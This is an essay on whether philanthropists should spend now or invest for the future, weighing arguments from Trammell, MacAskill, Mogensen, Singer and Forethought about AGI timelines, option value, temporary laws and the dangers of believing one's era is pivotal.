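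Few people have tried to run a fund for centuries. In an 80,000 Hours interview about patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell recalls that Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years. One city seems to have spent its share early, and the other bought bonds with low returns. A man named Holdeen set up a trust to pay out after a thousand years. His children sued, arguing partly that the trust would end up owning the world, and the judge let them have the money. These cases are too few to estimate how often such funds fail, but a loss rate of 1% a year may be optimistic.

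### Whether later people will be more influential

MacAskill also argues that people have become more influential over time because their knowledge and opportunities have improved. He expects both to keep improving, so future people should be able to do more good with the same money.

MacAskill asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have spent money on doing good or passed it on to us. Such a person knew nothing about asteroid strikes or supervolcanoes and could not have prevented them anyway. Educated Europeans at the time believed that witches could raise storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. Most important for MacAskill, they accepted slavery and torture, so they might have funded something terrible in the belief that it was good.

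The gap is smaller over a few decades but still visible. Nobody in 1970 had worked out the theory of nuclear winter. Population ethics, which studies how to value lives that may never begin, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If a donor today has a 60% chance of choosing the right project and a later donor will have an 80% chance, today's donor should pass the money on, even if waiting loses up to a fifth of what the right project is worth.

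Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, objected that philanthropists in the 1950s and 1960s worked to prevent nuclear war and eradicate smallpox, which both still look like good choices. Trammell agreed that there are arguments on both sides. He had already warned that we pick out successful donors with hindsight, and that donors today can't know whether later generations will admire their choices. That warning is fair, but it also applies to a fund's trustees in 2100, who won't know which of them people in 2200 will admire.

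A bigger difficulty is that knowledge can grow while opportunities disappear. MacAskill allows that someone in 1600 may have had an unusual chance to shape lasting values, for example through religion. Trammell gives an older example: early church councils decided whether Christian men had to be circumcised, and billions of people have lived with the result. A modern historian knows far more about the world than anyone at those councils but has much less influence over that decision.

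### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen doubts that moral progress makes people more influential in MacAskill's sense. A slave owner in 1600 who believed slavery was acceptable could still have freed his slaves, so his belief made him less likely to do good without reducing the good he could have done. The belief lowers his influence only under Mogensen's revised definition, which is the good that people would have done if they had tried.

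The line between spending and investing is harder to draw. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count changing a society's values as spending. Mogensen asks why persuading people to oppose torture should count as spending if persuading them to care about strangers counts as investment. The natural solution is to count anything aimed at the distant future as investment, but that would leave people who care mainly about the distant future with no choice between the two, because they would always be investing.

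Mogensen also points out that a rising trend in what spending can achieve is not enough to justify saving, because what people can achieve by investing may have risen just as fast. His logic is right, but the two could stay equal only if investment worked very badly. Suppose influence rises tenfold in 50 years while a fund grows 11.5-fold. With constant returns, spending the fund then would do 115 times as much good as spending the money today. Waiting would be no better only if the fund had about a 99% chance of being lost.

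The inductive argument therefore holds if money has a reasonable chance of reaching the future in the hands of people with good aims, and if those people can still change what matters.

### If AGI arrives within decades

AGI could make the second condition fail. If it arrives in ten years and settles most of what is still open about the future, a fund cannot usefully wait 200 years. It can wait ten at most, and the table shows that it would grow by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. Spending now would then be the better choice even if present opportunities were only slightly better than later ones. A training programme that takes several years to produce its first researchers would easily meet that standard.

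This reverses a point that Trammell made in 2020. He told Wiblin and colleagues that even if the next 400 years were all equally pivotal, donors should still invest, because they could spend a much larger fund in year 350. He thought spending now made sense only if this decade stood out, and he saw little reason to think it did. The expert panel surveyed in 2026 gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, which makes it easier to argue that this decade does stand out.

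Donors may still do best to spend faster without spending everything. Suppose events have a 10% chance each year of settling the future for good. With an interest rate of 5% and γ at 1, Trammell's formula gives a spending rate of 10% a year, compared with 1% when the yearly risk was 1%. The formula assumes that influence stays the same until the future is settled. If it peaks shortly before AGI arrives, donors should hold more money back for those years.

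Someone who is nearly sure that AGI will come soon may also have a reason to save. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI settles everything within a century and a 10% chance that the century is ordinary. A fund that earned 5% a year would be 131 times as large after a century, so with constant returns it would do about 13 times as much good in expectation as the same money spent today on equally good opportunities. If the good done grows only with the square root of spending (γ = 0.5), the advantage shrinks to about 15%. Most of the case for very patient giving comes from unlikely futures and from the assumption that huge funds would have enough good projects to pay for.

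Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Work that prepares for the earliest date is more neglected, and the risk of AI takeover is probably higher in that case. A later date gives people more time to learn and build up resources. For example, the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be between two and six times as large by 2035 as in 2027.

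Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage the larger reduction, but donors probably can't, because there are too few people to hire and too little time to train more. Forethought calls this a rough note, and its figures are judgements, but the distinction between people and money seems sound, since researchers can't save their time for later the way donors can invest their money.

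Nobody has good data on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time, and *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model of it. Without one, donors have to guess whether a million dollars will buy more safety in 2027 or in 2035.

### Keeping options open

Causal density, meaning many interacting causes, makes the choice harder. Trammell says a pivotal moment has to be sensitive to what people do but predictable enough for them to steer it. If causal density hides the effects of every action, people may do better to find out more first and avoid commitments they can't undo.

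The value of waiting for information is called option value. MacAskill gives the example of a donor whose best project today is worth 1. A later donor has a 50% chance of a project worth 2 and a 50% chance of one worth only 0.5, which averages 1.25, so today's donor should wait. If the chance of the better project is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and the donor should spend now. But delay is dangerous mainly when good options expire, and this example assumes that today's project will be gone later. If it were still available, waiting would be worth 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so the donor should wait in both.

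The same reasoning applies to laws. Suppose a government is choosing rules about who may control powerful AI, and has a 60% chance of choosing well. Good rules are worth 10 and bad rules are worth −10, so permanent rules are worth 2 on average. If the rules are temporary and the government can find out in time whether they are good, it can keep good rules and drop bad ones before they do much harm, which raises the average to 6. With a 95% chance of choosing well, permanent rules are worth 9 and temporary ones 9.5, so being able to change the rules adds little. Causal density keeps governments closer to 60% than to 95%, which makes temporary rules more attractive.

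However, temporary rules can lose their advantage if somebody else acts first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival settles the matter before the government reviews its temporary rules, and that permanent rules would have prevented this. If the rival's choice is worth 0, the temporary rules are worth 3 at 60% confidence, which is still more than the permanent ones. If the rival's choice is worth −10, the temporary rules are worth −2, and the government should make its rules permanent despite a 40% chance of getting them wrong.

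Waiting also has no value if people learn nothing from it. A government that can't tell good rules from bad ones after five years of using them has gained nothing by making them temporary. Causal density can prevent this learning, because it obscures the effects of past decisions as well as future ones. Waiting therefore makes the most sense when the evidence will arrive soon and the choice will still be open when it does. A single company may not be able to keep a choice open, as the small estimated effect of Anthropic's training delay suggests.

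### The case for acting early

MacAskill now favours more early action than he did in 2020, partly because of his own experience. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found them frustratingly speculative. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been wrong, because the ideas went on to shape the whole debate about AI. A few people with little money had a large effect because hardly anyone else was working on the subject. This is a single success remembered in hindsight, and it leaves out early ideas that went nowhere, but a donor who waited for a better time would have missed this opportunity.

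People could also leave hard problems to AI. If AI becomes much better than people at research, it might solve in a year what would take us decades, which is a much faster version of MacAskill's inductive argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for many problems but argues that some need to be dealt with sooner. A leader could use AI to seize power, or a company could claim resources in space, before anyone had AI advice that they trusted. Early work is most valuable on problems like these.

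MacAskill expects governments to start relying on AI advice much later than private companies, because governments have to deal with procurement rules, data privacy and doubts about legitimacy. He also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, since human decision-making will not speed up to match it. If a century of events happened in ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would last a little over a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who took part, thought American leaders would probably have acted much more aggressively with only 24 hours to decide.

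Kennedy's remark supports both early action and caution. Governments that plan early have less to decide in a hurry. Without plans, the belief that time is short may lead them to take the kind of risk he feared.

### The danger of believing that one's time is unique

People can also use the belief that everything depends on the next few years to excuse harmful acts. Li Si used such a belief to urge a war of conquest. Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, warns that viewing the world through the risk of extinction can shrink present problems to almost nothing while "justifying almost anything that increases our odds of surviving". In the version on Common Dreams (2021), he says that Marx's view of communism as the goal of all history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He does not accuse today's believers in the hinge of history of supporting atrocities, but adds that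 Marx had not foreseen what a regime would do in his name either.

Simple arithmetic can lead to such conclusions. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a million trillion saves a million lives in expectation. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so anyone can claim that their preferred policy achieves it. The harm the policy would do to people alive now is often much easier to predict.

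A pivotal period also makes exceptional measures more dangerous. In ordinary times, people can usually remove a government that took emergency powers it should not have. If AI lets governments make themselves permanent, the same mistake might last forever. People who worry about this kind of lock-in should therefore want stronger limits on their leaders, including leaders who promise to protect the future.

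But treating an extraordinary danger as ordinary is harmful too. MacAskill gives the example of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In January and February 2020, anyone who took the exponential growth in cases seriously had to conclude that life was about to change dramatically, which sounded like a claim that sensible people should distrust. Those who assumed that life would go on as usual lost time they could have used to prepare. Karnofsky, whom Singer criticises, draws no ethical conclusion from his claims about this century except that people should take the stakes seriously. People can do that while obeying the law, telling the truth and letting others check their reasoning.

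### What makes sense even if the period is merely important

Singer argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to help if we live at the hinge of history, and is good even if we don't. Prindle Institute (2022) defends a similar view, on the grounds that fairer institutions and better values would help future people respond to crises. It is hard to dispute that helping people in these ways is good, but if AGI is close, other work probably has a better chance of affecting how the period goes. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will be only fifteen in 2036, while researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities can affect what happens before then.

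Several measures would be worthwhile whether AI turns out to be the hinge of history or just another major technology:

- Better security at AI companies would make it harder for criminals as well as hostile governments to steal their models.
- Outside testing would catch ordinary faults as well as catastrophic ones.
- New AI laws with fixed review dates would let governments correct their mistakes.
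- Better measurements of how fast AI research is moving would help investors and workers as well as people worried about extinction.
- Courts, elections and a free press limit abuses of power with or without AI.

Many long projects also make sense under both views. If the panel's forecasts are right, a research institute that takes ten years to build has more than an 80% chance of being ready before AGI, so the risk of finishing too late reduces its expected value by less than a fifth. Forethought adds that work aimed at very early AGI can build a community of researchers who could move on to other problems if AGI takes longer.

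Spending an entire fund within a few years makes sense only if those years are much more influential than the ones that follow. A donor who believes this decade is important, but is unsure whether it is the most important, has good reason to spend heavily now and keep some money for the 2040s.
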